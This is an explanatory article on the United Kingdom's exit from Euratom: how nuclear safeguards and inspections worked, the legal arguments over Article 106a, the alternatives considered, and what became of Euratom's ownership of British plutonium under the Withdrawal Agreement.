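# The United Kingdom's withdrawal from Euratom and the safeguards regime that replaced it

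## What are nuclear safeguards, and what did Euratom do in Britain?

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, by treaty in 1957 to build up a nuclear industry together. Its officials inspect civil nuclear material in the member states, and it legally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium there. Euratom is a separate legal entity from the European Union, although the Union's institutions run it and its inspectors work for the European Commission, the Union's executive. The United Kingdom joined on 1 January 1973 and left on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules stayed in force in Britain until 31 December 2020. A domestic body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), then took over. It describes itself in its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* as the state's regulatory authority for safeguards.

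Safeguards are the checks by which a country shows others that its civil nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The explanatory notes to the *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018*, the law that prepared the British replacement for Euratom, list the usual tools: accounts of what each site holds and plans to do, visits by inspectors, containment measures, and cameras in selected facilities. The notes also distinguish safeguards from nuclear safety and nuclear security. For a can of plutonium powder in a store, safety means that the can does not leak or otherwise harm the people who work near it, and security means that nobody steals it. Safeguards mean that an outsider can confirm that the can is still there, that it holds what its owner declared, and that the owner has not taken any of the powder to make a bomb.

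Under safeguards, the party suspected of misusing nuclear material may be the company that runs the site or the country's government. This is why the UK Government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017) treats it as a fundamental principle that international inspectorates, independent of the country, carry out the verification.

Nuclear safeguards and nuclear safety were confused even at a parliamentary hearing. At the House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's hearing *Leaving the EU* (2017), a question about staffing, standards and safety drew an answer about Euratom's cameras and laboratories. David Senior of ONR explained that these were part of safeguarding, which was "quite different from nuclear safety". The distinction mattered because British law and a British regulator already dealt with safety, but nothing comparable existed for safeguards. ONR gave these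 existing safety arrangements as the reason it had found no significant direct impact on nuclear safety from leaving Euratom, in evidence to the House of Lords committee that produced the UK Parliament's *Brexit: energy security*.

### Why anyone counts plutonium and enriched uranium

The civil nuclear industry routinely handles materials very close to those needed for nuclear weapons. Natural uranium is mostly an isotope that cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can. Most power reactors need only a few per cent uranium-235 and weapons need far more, but the machines that enrich uranium for reactors can, with time and rearrangement, enrich it for weapons. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium fuel is used. A reprocessing plant can dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium, which can then be made into new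 fuel or a weapon.

Sudakovova (2019), in *BREXATOM*, a study for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, describes how a state might misuse civil nuclear facilities. It could remove material from a peaceful plant and falsify the records to hide the loss. It could also make undeclared plutonium in a research or power reactor, or produce highly enriched uranium in a low-enrichment plant. Accounts and inspections are meant to detect such misuse early and to deter states from attempting it by making early detection likely.

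There is also a commercial reason for safeguards. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), then the responsible ministry, argued in its impact assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), that they correct a failure of information. A country that sells uranium or reactor parts cannot see what the buyer intends to do with them, and without a trustworthy check it will sell less or nothing at all. This reason arguably mattered more than the first for Britain, which already openly had nuclear weapons.

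### Why a state with the bomb accepts inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which Britain signed in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III obliges them to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide inspectorate linked to the United Nations. The standard wording of their comprehensive agreements, repeated in the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2014, gives the Agency the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities.

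Article III does not impose that duty on the five weapon states. As Sudakovova explains, the treaty's main purpose was to stop the bomb from spreading to countries that lacked it, and inspections were not needed to establish that Britain makes nuclear weapons. All five have nonetheless signed voluntary offer agreements, under which a weapon state opens civil facilities to the IAEA and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. Britain was the first to do so. Its three-way agreement with the IAEA and Euratom came into force on 14 August 1978 and covered civil material throughout the country, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only".

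That exclusion gave Britain the right to remove a facility from the list or withdraw material from the agreement altogether, a right no non-weapon state has under a comprehensive agreement. By 2017, according to the UK Government, withdrawals involved only small quantities for uses such as calibrating instruments, making radiation detectors and shielding. A supplement known as an additional protocol followed in 2004 and widened what Britain declared to the IAEA. According to Sudakovova, it was partly meant to help the Agency detect undeclared work in non-weapon states, through British reports on nuclear research done jointly with them.

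Policy@Manchester (2017), the University of Manchester's policy blog, concluded that Britain, as a nuclear-weapon state, was, strictly speaking, exempt from safeguards inspections. This is correct under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but before 2021 Britain had heavier obligations under the Euratom Treaty, which makes no distinction between members with nuclear weapons and members without them. Article 84 excluded material in military establishments or being processed for defence. Euratom's inspectors had access to everything on the civil side, and there was no list of eligible sites from which Britain could remove one.

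### Two inspectorates, one set of books

Britain therefore had two layers of inspection. Euratom's was compulsory and covered the civil sector, including places with very small stocks. The IAEA received design information and accounts for all the listed civil facilities but sent inspectors only to those it had chosen. In 2017 these included parts of Sellafield, the reprocessing and storage complex in Cumbria, and the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst in Cheshire. BEIS judged Euratom's regime more intensive, with more frequent inspections and more reporting by operators.

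Operators sent their safeguards paperwork to Euratom through ONR, and Euratom passed on to the IAEA what it needed. An operator first submitted a document called the basic technical characteristics, which described what the plant did and how the operator measured its material. It then submitted regular accounts under a 2005 Commission regulation: reports of every inventory change, balance reports, lists of the stock physically present, and advance notice of imports and exports. Organisations with small inventories could report less.

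The unit of account was the material balance area, a bounded part of a site in which the operator can measure every transfer and the whole stock. As in a shop's stocktaking, the amount at the last count, plus what has come in and minus what has gone out, should match the amount now present. A gap may be a measurement error, a clerical slip or a diversion, and the inspector's job is to find out which.

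The UK Government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018) describes how Euratom's staff checked the accounts. Software checked that each electronic declaration was on time, complete and internally consistent. A second automated check, transit matching, paired every declared shipment within the Community with a declared receipt. If a British plant reported sending uranium to a Dutch one, for example, there had to be a matching Dutch entry. Officials then compared the declarations with the operator's accounting records, and the accounting records with the plant's operating records, partly from their desks and partly on site. They also returned from time to time to confirm that the technical description of the installation was still accurate.

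Records alone do not prove that the material exists, since a careful forger can make false books agree. Inspectors therefore measured and sampled the stock itself. At large installations they used portable and fixed instruments, along with surveillance cameras and tamper-proof seals, which gave them a record of movements between visits that did not depend on the operator. At small sites they used simpler methods.

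Euratom and the IAEA carried out some inspections jointly. They had agreed in 1992 to share methods and laboratory capacity and to avoid duplicating work, while each still reached its own conclusions. Euratom had an unusual dual role, because it was Britain's outside inspectorate but also did the work that a national authority does elsewhere, keeping the country's nuclear accounts and producing findings for the IAEA to verify. When Britain left Euratom, it lost both its outside inspectorate and the body that kept its nuclear accounts.

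### What else Euratom did

Inspection was only one item in a longer list. The Euratom Treaty sets eight tasks, and those that mattered most in Britain come down to six functions:

- Inspection: Commission officials checked the accounts and the physical stocks of civil nuclear sites.
- Ownership: Euratom held legal title to special fissile material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, while the holders kept nearly complete control over its use.
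- Supply: under a common policy meant to give all users regular and equitable access to ores and fuel, the Euratom Supply Agency concluded the supply contracts and had an option to buy material produced in the member states.
- Treaties with outside suppliers: Euratom made nuclear cooperation agreements on behalf of its members, and these set the terms of trade with countries such as the United States and Japan.
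- The nuclear common market: specialised materials and equipment, investment capital and nuclear specialists could move freely between member states.
- Research: Euratom paid for shared programmes and facilities, above all in nuclear fusion.

The Supply Agency also oversaw the supply chains of medical isotopes, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Doctors use these short-lived radioactive materials in scans and treatment.

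Britain had a large stake in Euratom's research. The Joint European Torus at Culham in Oxfordshire, Europe's largest fusion device, served more than 40 European laboratories. The Nuclear Industry Association told the Lords committee that Euratom paid about £50 million a year for its operation, which employed 500 skilled workers. Another witness, the Nuclear Innovation and Research Office, said that all EU funding for British civil nuclear research came to £47 million in 2015/16, out of a total of £217 million. The two figures cannot both be exact for the same year, but they are similar in size.

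Rupert Cowen, a nuclear lawyer who gave evidence at the same Commons hearing as Senior, pointed out that some of Euratom's work fulfilled obligations Britain owed under other treaties, which leaving would not cancel. Safeguards reporting to the IAEA is the clearest example. The common market and the research and investment schemes had no basis in other treaties and would disappear unless someone negotiated a substitute.

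### How much inspecting Britain took

BEIS counted around 100 British facilities under Euratom safeguards, including enrichment and fuel plants, working power stations, decommissioned sites, waste stores and research centres. The 2017 factsheet gives a figure of more than 100 "facilities or other duty holders" and reports that Euratom carried out some 220 inspections in Britain in 2014, which took about 1,000 person-days. The Lords report repeats those numbers from evidence by the Institute of Physics, so it is probably not an independent count.

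BEIS calculated from Euratom's annual report for the same year that Britain accounted for about 26% of Euratom's inspection person-days. IEMA's *Government should delay departure from Euratom after Brexit*, a news report from the environmental managers' professional body, cites a similar estimate from members of Parliament, who put Britain's share of staff time at around a quarter. If 1,000 person-days were 26% of the total, Euratom spent roughly 3,850 across the whole Community, including about 2,850 in the other 27 member states.

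The IAEA carried out 2,114 inspections worldwide in 2014. Euratom's 220 in Britain were equal to about a tenth of that number. The ratio is rough, because joint visits can appear in both totals and inspections vary in the effort they involve. Still, it shows that Euratom inspected Britain much more closely than the Non-Proliferation Treaty required for a weapon state.

The frequency of Euratom's inspections varied greatly between sites. Inspectors were at Sellafield in about three weeks out of every four, or about 39 weeks a year. They visited enrichment plants monthly, power stations less often, and some holders of small stocks only once in several years. The factsheet does not break down the 1,000 person-days by site, but if we assume for illustration that a typical visit kept two inspectors busy for five days, Sellafield would have taken about 390 person-days.

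The reason is the form of the material. *Euratom safeguards in 2013* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2014) reported 854,911 kilograms of plutonium under Euratom safeguards at the end of 2013, compared with 9,585 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The plutonium figure includes material still inside irradiated fuel, where it is mixed with intensely radioactive waste and sealed in large assemblies that an inspector can count one by one. Anyone who wanted that plutonium for a weapon would first need a reprocessing plant to separate it, which is the hardest step. Sellafield reprocessed fuel and stored plutonium that had already been separated.

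Separated plutonium is also harder to keep account of. A plant that handles it as liquid or powder must weigh and analyse it because there are no whole items to count, and every measurement has some error. An error of 0.1 per cent on ten tonnes is ten kilograms, enough for a bomb. Inspectors cannot resolve that uncertainty with one visit a year. They need frequent measurements, samples, and cameras and seals to cover the time in between. The IAEA, which could choose from all the listed British sites, had also selected Sellafield's plutonium.

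Dame Sue Ion, who then chaired Euratom's Science and Technology Committee, told the Commons hearing that the cameras, costly measuring equipment and laboratories used for this work belonged to Euratom, which also employed the staff. ONR forwarded the operators' reports to Euratom, received formal notice of each inspection and a copy of the letter that followed it, and supported the inspectors of both bodies.

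## Why did leaving the European Union mean leaving Euratom?

Voters in the referendum of 2016 chose whether the United Kingdom should remain a member of the European Union or leave it. Euratom was not on the ballot paper. According to Silke Goldberg, a specialist in European law and nuclear power whose views Sudakovova reports, it does not seem to have come up in the debates before the vote either. Withdrawal then took four and a half years:

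- 23 June 2016: a majority voted to leave the European Union.
- 29 March 2017: Theresa May, the Prime Minister, notified the European Council, where the Union's heads of government meet, that Britain intended to leave both the Union and Euratom.
- 31 January 2020: Britain left both.
- 31 December 2020: the transition period ended, and with it the force of Euratom's rules in Britain.

In January 2017, in the explanatory notes to the bill that authorised the notification, the government had disclosed that it meant to leave Euratom too. Lawyers and members of Parliament began arguing almost at once about whether it had to leave.

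### The wording of Article 106a

The government's main argument was that the Union and Euratom are "uniquely legally joined". Herbert Smith Freehills' *The UK's relationship with Euratom* records that ministers pointed to Euratom's use of the Union's Commission, Council of Ministers and Court of Justice. The legal link is Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty, as set out in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Its first paragraph lists articles of the Union's treaties that "shall apply to this Treaty", including Article 50, the Union's exit clause. Under the second, references in those articles to the Union or its treaties are read as references to Euratom or the Euratom Treaty. Under the third, the Union's treaties cannot override the Euratom Treaty.

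Article 50 begins, "Any Member State may decide to withdraw from the Union". Replacing "the Union" with "Euratom" produces a second exit clause, which gives member states a right to withdraw from Euratom by the same procedure. Nothing in the wording makes notice under one clause count as notice under the other.

David Jones, a Conservative MP and former Brexit minister, drew the opposite conclusion in a July 2017 Commons debate (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall*, 2017). He quoted the first two paragraphs of Article 106a and concluded that notice to leave the Union would automatically have been notice to leave Euratom. But the second paragraph replaces "the Union" with "Euratom", so his conclusion holds only if "Union" means both bodies at once.

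The rest of the list gave the government a better argument. Peers (2017), in *The UK Brexits Euratom*, pointed out that Article 106a brings in many other articles, mostly about institutions. If Britain had left the Union but stayed in Euratom, it would on a literal reading have kept its members of the European Parliament, a commissioner, a role on the Council and judges on the Union's courts. Peers, a law professor at the University of Essex, found it hard to believe that the drafters intended this. He also noted that the Union and Euratom had always had the same members. This is weaker evidence, because it shows only that no country had yet tried to belong to one without the other.

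Opponents started from the fact that Euratom is legally separate from the EU. Södersten (2018) notes in *Brexit, Euratom and nuclear proliferation* that the Euratom treaty also has no end date. A report for the UK Environmental Law Association, written by lawyers from two barristers' and solicitors' firms and summarised in 39 Essex Chambers' *Brexit and Environmental Law*, concluded that the two withdrawals were legally separate, however the politicians chose to conduct them. Herbert Smith Freehills, Goldberg's firm, also held that the government had no legal duty to leave Euratom.

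Yet the firm also listed the changes that staying would have required. Britain and the other members would have had to amend the Euratom Treaty so that the Union's institutions had authority over Britain for nuclear purposes only. They would also have needed a new way to choose British representatives and a basis for a country outside the Union to pay into Euratom's budget. The firm thought these obstacles could be overcome, but peers could not imagine the remaining members agreeing to the changes.

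The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. The treaty did not require Britain to give notice to Euratom, and the government overstated its case when it implied otherwise. But the treaty also offered no workable way for a country outside the Union to remain a full member, and Britain could not have created one without the consent of the other members.

### The British statute and the letter

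The government's second argument came from domestic law. Under the European Union (Amendment) Act 2008, references to the EU in British statutes include Euratom. Leech and Cowen, in *Brexit white paper confuses Euratom debate*, denied that this was a reason to believe that leaving the EU entailed leaving Euratom. They were right, because Parliament's definition of a term in its own statutes cannot settle what a European treaty requires. But the definition could give the Prime Minister power to notify withdrawal from Euratom under an act that named only the EU. *The dangers of fission* (2017), an analysis by the London barristers at Monckton Chambers, read the government's explanatory notes as claiming no more than that.

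May's letter also counts against the idea of an automatic exit. In the text reprinted in IBTimes UK's *Brexit talks begin*, she notified the European Council of Britain's intention to leave the Union, then "in addition" gave a second notification for Euratom, citing Article 50 "as applied by Article 106a". (Herbert Smith Freehills wrongly stated that the notice did not refer to Article 106a.) Monckton Chambers inferred that May did not think the first notification was enough for Euratom, since the second would otherwise have been pointless.

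Another possible explanation is that the government gave notice to leave Euratom as a legal precaution. Ed Vaizey, a Conservative MP who wanted to stay in Euratom, told the Commons that the government had served the notice "on a technicality". He said ministers had received legal advice that their Article 50 notice might otherwise be ineffective (Parallel Parliament, *Euratom Membership*, 2017). If so, a government unsure whether the two exits were linked could protect its exit from the EU by giving notice of both.

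Ministers never stated plainly that the law left them no choice. Barristers at Monckton Chambers conjectured that they were avoiding a legal challenge. Whatever the motive, the legal risk was real. A court could have been asked to check such a claim, and a British court would probably have referred the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the only court that could settle it.

No court ruled on whether leaving the Union meant leaving Euratom. The nearest case was *Shindler and Others v Council of the European Union* (2018), in which thirteen British citizens living elsewhere in the Union asked the General Court of the European Union to annul the decision that had opened negotiations on leaving both the Union and Euratom. The court dismissed the case as inadmissible because it held that the decision did not directly affect the citizens' legal situation. Peers (2018), in *How to protect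 the rights of UK citizens in the EU27*, noted that the court therefore did not reach the merits, so the meaning of Article 106a remained untested.

### How much the European Court of Justice mattered

May's conditions for Brexit, her "red lines", included ending the European Court of Justice's jurisdiction over Britain. Euratom membership was incompatible with that because the Court also enforces the Euratom Treaty. Smith explained in *The Nuclear Safeguards Bill may not protect the UK's nuclear industry* that membership crossed another red line, because members must give nuclear specialists freedom of movement.

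There is good evidence that the Court's oversight was one reason for leaving. In January 2017 IBTimes UK reported that the government had justified leaving Euratom by citing both the legal link and the oversight by the Court that continued membership would bring. A committee of the Dutch parliament took Britain's case to be about the Court's oversight and rejected it. According to Utility Week, the committee found "no legal need" to extend the Article 50 procedure to Euratom. Albert Owen, the Labour MP who opened the July 2017 debate, called the Court "a political reason, not a legal reason".

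Other evidence suggests that officials sincerely thought the law required exit. An unnamed senior Whitehall source claimed that the British government and the European Commission had both thought so, according to a *Guardian* report quoted by Monckton Chambers. Jesse Norman, then the energy minister, told a Lords committee in February 2017 that the notification was a "regrettable necessity", though Monckton Chambers observed that this could mean a political necessity as well as a legal one.

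Outsiders know of the legal advice only second-hand, so the weight of each motive is uncertain. The motives are compatible, though, and may explain different decisions. Doubt about the law is enough to explain why May gave notice to Euratom, but not why the government made no serious attempt to get the treaty changed so that Britain could stay. The red line probably explains that, because any form of membership would have kept the Court's jurisdiction.

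The objection to the Court was one of principle, since its rulings had rarely affected the British nuclear industry. In *Brexit, Euratom and Article 50*, Armstrong found only a handful that involved both Euratom and Britain, mostly about protecting workers from radiation. Not every supporter of Brexit shared the objection. Vaizey cited Dominic Cummings, who had run the Leave campaign and argued against leaving Euratom.

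### The alternatives of 2017 and 2018

**Continued membership.** The opposition made the first attempt in February 2017, when it proposed an amendment, New Clause 192, that would have made the government treat leaving Euratom as separate from leaving the Union. Galsworthy recounts that the Commons defeated it by 49 votes. Industry witnesses later told the Lords committee that staying in would be the best outcome, and Owen put it first among his options in July. By then May had given notice, which added a new obstacle to the treaty changes described above. Herbert Smith Freehills thought that altering the notice would need the consent of the other 27 members. Altering it would also have implied that Britain could take back its notice to the Union, which was then an open legal question that the government did not want to raise. Armstrong also connected the two, saying that Britain could change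 its mind about Brexit if it could do so about Euratom.

Article 206 of the Euratom Treaty allows association agreements with outside countries that involve "reciprocal rights and obligations, common action and special procedures". Owen proposed this as a second option, and Monckton Chambers suggested a temporary extension of full membership without a vote, followed by a form of associate membership. The only readily available model was Switzerland's agreement, which covers research and training. Angela Hepworth of EDF, which was building the Hinkley Point C power station, told the Lords committee that such an agreement would not address the company's main concern, the movement of fuel, components, information and staff.

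A wider association was possible in theory, but Britain would have had to design it from scratch. According to the UK Parliament, the minister told the same committee that he could not say the government would seek associate membership "because there is no definition of that". The European Parliament would also have had to consent and the Council to agree unanimously, so Austria, which opposes nuclear power and had already objected to Britain's subsidy for Hinkley Point, could have vetoed the agreement.

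Owen's remaining option was a cooperation agreement under Article 101, like those Euratom already had with outside suppliers. He called it "third-country membership", though Britain would not have been a member. Such an agreement needs only a qualified majority in the Council, meaning 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the population. It was the least ambitious option, and Britain eventually got a cooperation agreement with Euratom as a separate party.

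**Euratom inspections under contract.** In December 2017 the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee asked the government to keep as close an association with Euratom as possible and to have it continue providing safeguards in Britain. The committee's chair, Rachel Reeves, argued that a domestic replacement would cost millions, fall short of Euratom's standards and might not be ready in time (Wired-Gov, *UK should stay within Euratom regime and ECJ jurisdiction*).

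The idea had some basis in the treaty. Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* allows the Community to make "agreements or contracts with a third State", but only "within the limits of its powers and jurisdiction". It is doubtful that Euratom's inspectors could have kept their full powers in a country outside the Community, and lawyers never had to settle the question. Monckton Chambers had warned that any such arrangement would mean accepting the authority of the Commission and the Court. Smith's two red lines therefore ruled out the contract almost as firmly as they ruled out membership. In any case, the government had already introduced the bill to transfer the inspectors' work to ONR.

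The proposal for a longer transition made the fewest demands on the treaties and came closest to success. Britain was at first due to leave in March 2019, two years after the notification. In May 2017 the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee recommended that Britain delay its departure from Euratom or negotiate a transition of more than three years. In December it asked for an extended transition for the civil nuclear sector, or for Euratom's continued support. The Lords committee then asked the government to examine a transition for Euratom alone. It sensibly inferred from Theresa May's letter that, if she had given two notifications, the two exits could perhaps follow different timetables.

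Herbert Smith Freehills had expected that all the members of Euratom might need to agree to a transition, which would give Austria and others leverage over Britain in the wider negotiations. The Withdrawal Agreement instead put Euratom under the same eleven-month transition as the rest of Brexit. The transition and the earlier delays to exit kept Euratom's rules in force in Britain for 21 months longer than the original timetable allowed. None of this extra time came from a separate settlement for the nuclear industry.

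## Who owned the fissile material, and what happened to it on exit?

Until 31 December 2020, Euratom owned the plutonium and enriched uranium in Britain's civil nuclear industry. The material was in stores at Sellafield, in the enrichment plant at Capenhurst and in fuel at British power stations. When the transition period ended, it stayed where it was, but Euratom's title lapsed, and so did its involvement with most of the stock. Some of the material, however, was held for companies and governments in the remaining member states, and Euratom kept many of an owner's powers over it.

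### What it meant for Euratom to own plutonium

Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, "Special fissile materials shall be the property of the Community." This covers whatever a member state, a person or an "undertaking" (a company or institution) has produced or imported, provided that Euratom's safeguards apply to it. Defence material was outside those safeguards, so Euratom never owned the plutonium in British warheads. It did not own ores or natural uranium either. Article 91 leaves the ownership of everything else to national law.

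Article 86 makes special fissile material the property of Euratom, but Article 87 gives most of the rights of ownership to whoever holds it. Holders have an "unlimited right of use and consumption" of any such material that has properly come into their possession, provided they comply with safeguards and with health and safety rules and respect the Euratom Supply Agency's option to buy. A power company could load fuel that belonged to Euratom into its reactor and use it up without owing Euratom anything.

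Under Articles 88 and 89, the Supply Agency keeps a special account of the value of all this material. If a reprocessing plant separates plutonium worth £1 million, Euratom becomes the owner, so the Agency credits the plant with £1 million. But Euratom leaves the plutonium at the plant, so the Agency also debits the plant by £1 million, and nobody pays anything. If the plutonium then loses half its value, the plant bears the loss, because Article 89 rules out any gain or loss for Euratom. Money would change hands only if the plant gave the plutonium back, in which case Euratom would owe the plant the value of the material.

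Euratom's ownership therefore looks like a formality, since Euratom could not use the plutonium or profit from it and did not look after it. The best evidence that it was more than a formality is that Euratom had considerable power over where the material went. Some of that power came from the Supply Agency's contracts and its option to buy under Article 52(2)(b), which the law firm Reed Smith's briefing *The Euratom Treaty* (2017) quotes. The treaty's safeguards chapter also let the Commission order holders to deposit surplus special fissile material in supervised stores until they asked for it back. If a company broke the safeguards rules, the Commission could take its nuclear material away.

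However, few of these powers depended on ownership, so it added little to Euratom's day-to-day control. The Supply Agency's option and contracts, and the Commission's power to take material away, also covered ores and natural uranium, which Euratom did not own. If the member states had deleted Article 86, Euratom could have kept inspecting material, concluding contracts and punishing offenders much as before.

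Euratom's title might have mattered where the treaty's specific powers did not apply. For example, if a company went bankrupt and its creditors wanted to sell its plutonium, Euratom could have objected as the owner, which an inspectorate cannot do. The European side evidently valued these leftover rights, since the exit terms preserve them for some of the material in Britain.

### Article 83 of the Withdrawal Agreement

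Ownership came up early in the exit talks. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet EU withdrawal negotiations* lists legal and technical issues about nuclear material among the subjects of the first phase, which dealt with what the EU considered necessary for an orderly exit. In *Nuclear materials and safeguards issues* (2017), the UK government proposed that title to the material in Britain should pass to whoever had the right to use it. According to World Nuclear News' *UK government charts legal route out of Euratom*, this was to apply whether the holder was in Britain, in the EU or elsewhere.

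In *NIA comment on European Commission position paper on nuclear materials* (2017), Tom Greatrex, chief executive of the Nuclear Industry Association, said it was critical to settle the ownership of fissile material before March 2019. Without a settlement, companies in Britain would have been using and trading material that belonged to Euratom, whose law no longer applied there.

Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) adopted the British principle, with a large exception for holders in the EU.

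Paragraph 1 ends Euratom's ownership of special fissile material that was in the United Kingdom at the end of the transition period and to which Article 86 had applied. Because the rule depends on where the material was, enriched uranium that a British company had at a French fuel plant at that time would have remained Euratom's property.

Under paragraph 2, the holder of the unlimited right of use and consumption becomes the new owner of the material, and under paragraph 4, holders keep their right of use. A British holder therefore both owns the material and has the right to use it.

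Paragraph 3 contains the exception. It applies where the holder is a member state, or a person or company established in one, and its stated purpose is to protect Euratom's common supply policy and the nuclear common market, including the level of safeguards on the material. It has five parts:

- (a) Euratom can require that the material go into the Supply Agency's stores or into others that the Commission supervises or can supervise. This is subject to the agreement's general duty of good faith.
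- (b) Euratom can conclude contracts to supply the material to buyers in Britain or in any other country outside the Community.
- (c) Most of the article on exports in the Commission's 2005 safeguards regulation, which requires advance notice, continues to apply.
- (d) The authorities of the holder's own member state must authorise any export to a country outside the EU.
- (e) Euratom can exercise any other right that ownership under Article 86 would have given it.

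Part (e) nearly cancels the effect of paragraph 2. A holder in the EU becomes the owner, but Euratom can still do whatever an owner could do under Article 86, so the change of title means much less for this material than for British stock.

Euratom would find some of these powers hard to use, because its inspectors no longer have a right to enter Sellafield. For the Commission to supervise the storage of the plutonium at Sellafield, either Britain would have to agree to supervision there or the plutonium would have to be shipped overseas. Euratom has more power over the owners, because a German or Italian company is still subject to Euratom law at home, wherever its plutonium is.

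### Three cans of plutonium

Suppose that a Sellafield store held three cans of separated plutonium on 31 December 2020. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body responsible for Sellafield, had the right to use the first can, a German utility the second, and a Japanese utility the third.

Euratom owned the material in the NDA's can until the end of the transition period, when ownership passed to the NDA. Paragraph 3 does not apply, so Euratom has no further say in what happens to the material.

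The German utility also became the owner of its can of plutonium, but its ownership was subject to all of paragraph 3. If it wanted to sell the plutonium to a buyer in Canada, Euratom would have the right to conclude the supply contract. The utility would have to comply with the rules on advance notice and get export authorisation from the German authorities, even though the can would leave from Cumbria. Britain would presumably require its own export licence. Euratom could instead call for the can to go into a supervised store.

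It is harder to say whether Euratom ever owned the can of Japanese plutonium. The plutonium was separated in Britain from spent fuel sent from Japan. The energy minister Michael Shanks told Parliament that other countries had sent spent fuel for reprocessing, all of it before 2010, and that British reprocessing stopped in 2022 (Shanks (2025), in *Plutonium*). *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from the Japanese government's Office for Atomic Energy Policy, is consistent with this and describes the plutonium as material separated under Japanese utilities' reprocessing contracts and not yet returned. A Japanese utility could therefore argue that Article 86 covers only what someone has "produced or imported", and that accepting fuel for treatment and promising to return the products is not importing it in the ordinary sense.

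But Article 86 probably did cover the Japanese can, although no court seems to have ruled on the point. The spent fuel already contained plutonium when it arrived, a British plant separated that plutonium, and Euratom's safeguards applied to it. Article 86 sets no further condition. The treaty's supply chapter exempts material that a company processes for a foreign customer and then returns abroad, so the drafters clearly knew how to write such an exemption, but the ownership chapter has none. The British government also appears to have believed that Euratom owned such material, since its 2017 proposal for transferring Euratom's title covered holders outside the EU.

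The answer does not affect who owns the can now. If Euratom had title, paragraph 2 transferred it to the utility. If Euratom never had title, Article 83 had nothing to transfer, and the utility presumably remained the owner under its contract. Paragraph 3 is irrelevant in both cases because Japan is not a member state. The Japanese utility therefore faces fewer European restrictions on its plutonium after Brexit than the German one does, though the countries that supplied the original uranium may still have rights of consent over where the plutonium goes.

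One holder in the EU has recently sold such material. In February 2025, *Management of Italian nuclear materials in the UK* (Shanks, 2025) announced that the NDA would take over about 1.58 tonnes of separated plutonium and 700 tonnes of reprocessed uranium from an Italian counterpart. The Euratom Supply Agency had agreed to the transactions, even though all of the material was already in Britain, where Euratom's rules had ceased to apply four years earlier. Its agreement looks like an application of paragraph 3, but Shanks did not mention Article 83, and the Agency may instead have relied on its general powers over the supply contracts of companies in member states.

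The minister added that the revenue from the deal would cover the cost of managing the material, so the NDA received money for taking the plutonium. Separated plutonium is expensive to guard and store, and few reactors can use it, so an owner may be glad to be rid of it. That may help explain why nobody fought very hard over who should get Euratom's title.

### How much there is, and whose it is

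Britain held 140.9 tonnes of separated civil plutonium at the end of 2024, according to the latest official figures (ONR, *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*). Foreign bodies owned 24.1 tonnes of this, leaving 116.8 tonnes owned by Britain. Of the total, 137.5 tonnes was in the product stores of reprocessing plants. A further 31 tonnes of plutonium was still in spent fuel.

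The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, lists the main foreign owners in *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). It puts the civil plutonium declared by all reporting countries at about 379 tonnes, so roughly 37 per cent was in Britain. France declared 113.7 tonnes, Russia 66.1 and the United States 49.4.

The 2024 figures predate the Italian sale, which moved 1.58 tonnes from foreign to British ownership without changing the total. The right-hand column below adjusts the figures for the sale.

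| Owner of separated plutonium in Britain | End of 2024 (tonnes) | After the Italian sale (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 | 118.4 |
| Japan | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Italy | 1.6 | 0 |
| Others | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 140.9 | 140.9 |

Any German plutonium is in the row for other owners. Germany does not report how much plutonium it has abroad, but IPFM believes the total is less than a tonne. With the Italian material gone, paragraph 3 of Article 83, the elaborate exception that the EU negotiated, can therefore apply to at most about 0.8 tonnes of separated plutonium in Britain, less than 1 per cent of the stock. It can also apply to enriched uranium.

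Japan's share is far larger and has hardly changed. The Office for Atomic Energy Policy recorded 21,713 kilograms of plutonium in Britain at the end of 2024 and 21,693 a year later. Its figures allow for radioactive decay, which would account for the small fall. Japan's policy is to have its plutonium made abroad into mixed oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium that some ordinary power reactors can use, and then to ship the fuel home. About 1.3 tonnes went from France to Japan in 2025.

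### The decision to immobilise the British stock

Britain once had similar plans for its own plutonium. After a consultation in 2011, the government provisionally chose to reuse it as MOX but remained open to other proposals. By 2015 it was considering immobilisation, but it made no decision then (IPFM, *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium*, 2025).

On 24 January 2025, the government announced in a ministerial statement that it would work with the NDA to immobilise the British-owned plutonium at Sellafield (UK Parliament's *Plutonium Disposition Strategy* (2025)). Immobilisation means turning the plutonium into a stable solid from which it would be very difficult to recover. The solid would then go into a geological disposal facility deep underground. Ministers argued that indefinite storage would leave future generations with a security risk and a proliferation problem.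 The NDA had compared reuse with immobilisation and found that immobilisation would put the material "beyond reach" soonest and with the greatest confidence of success.

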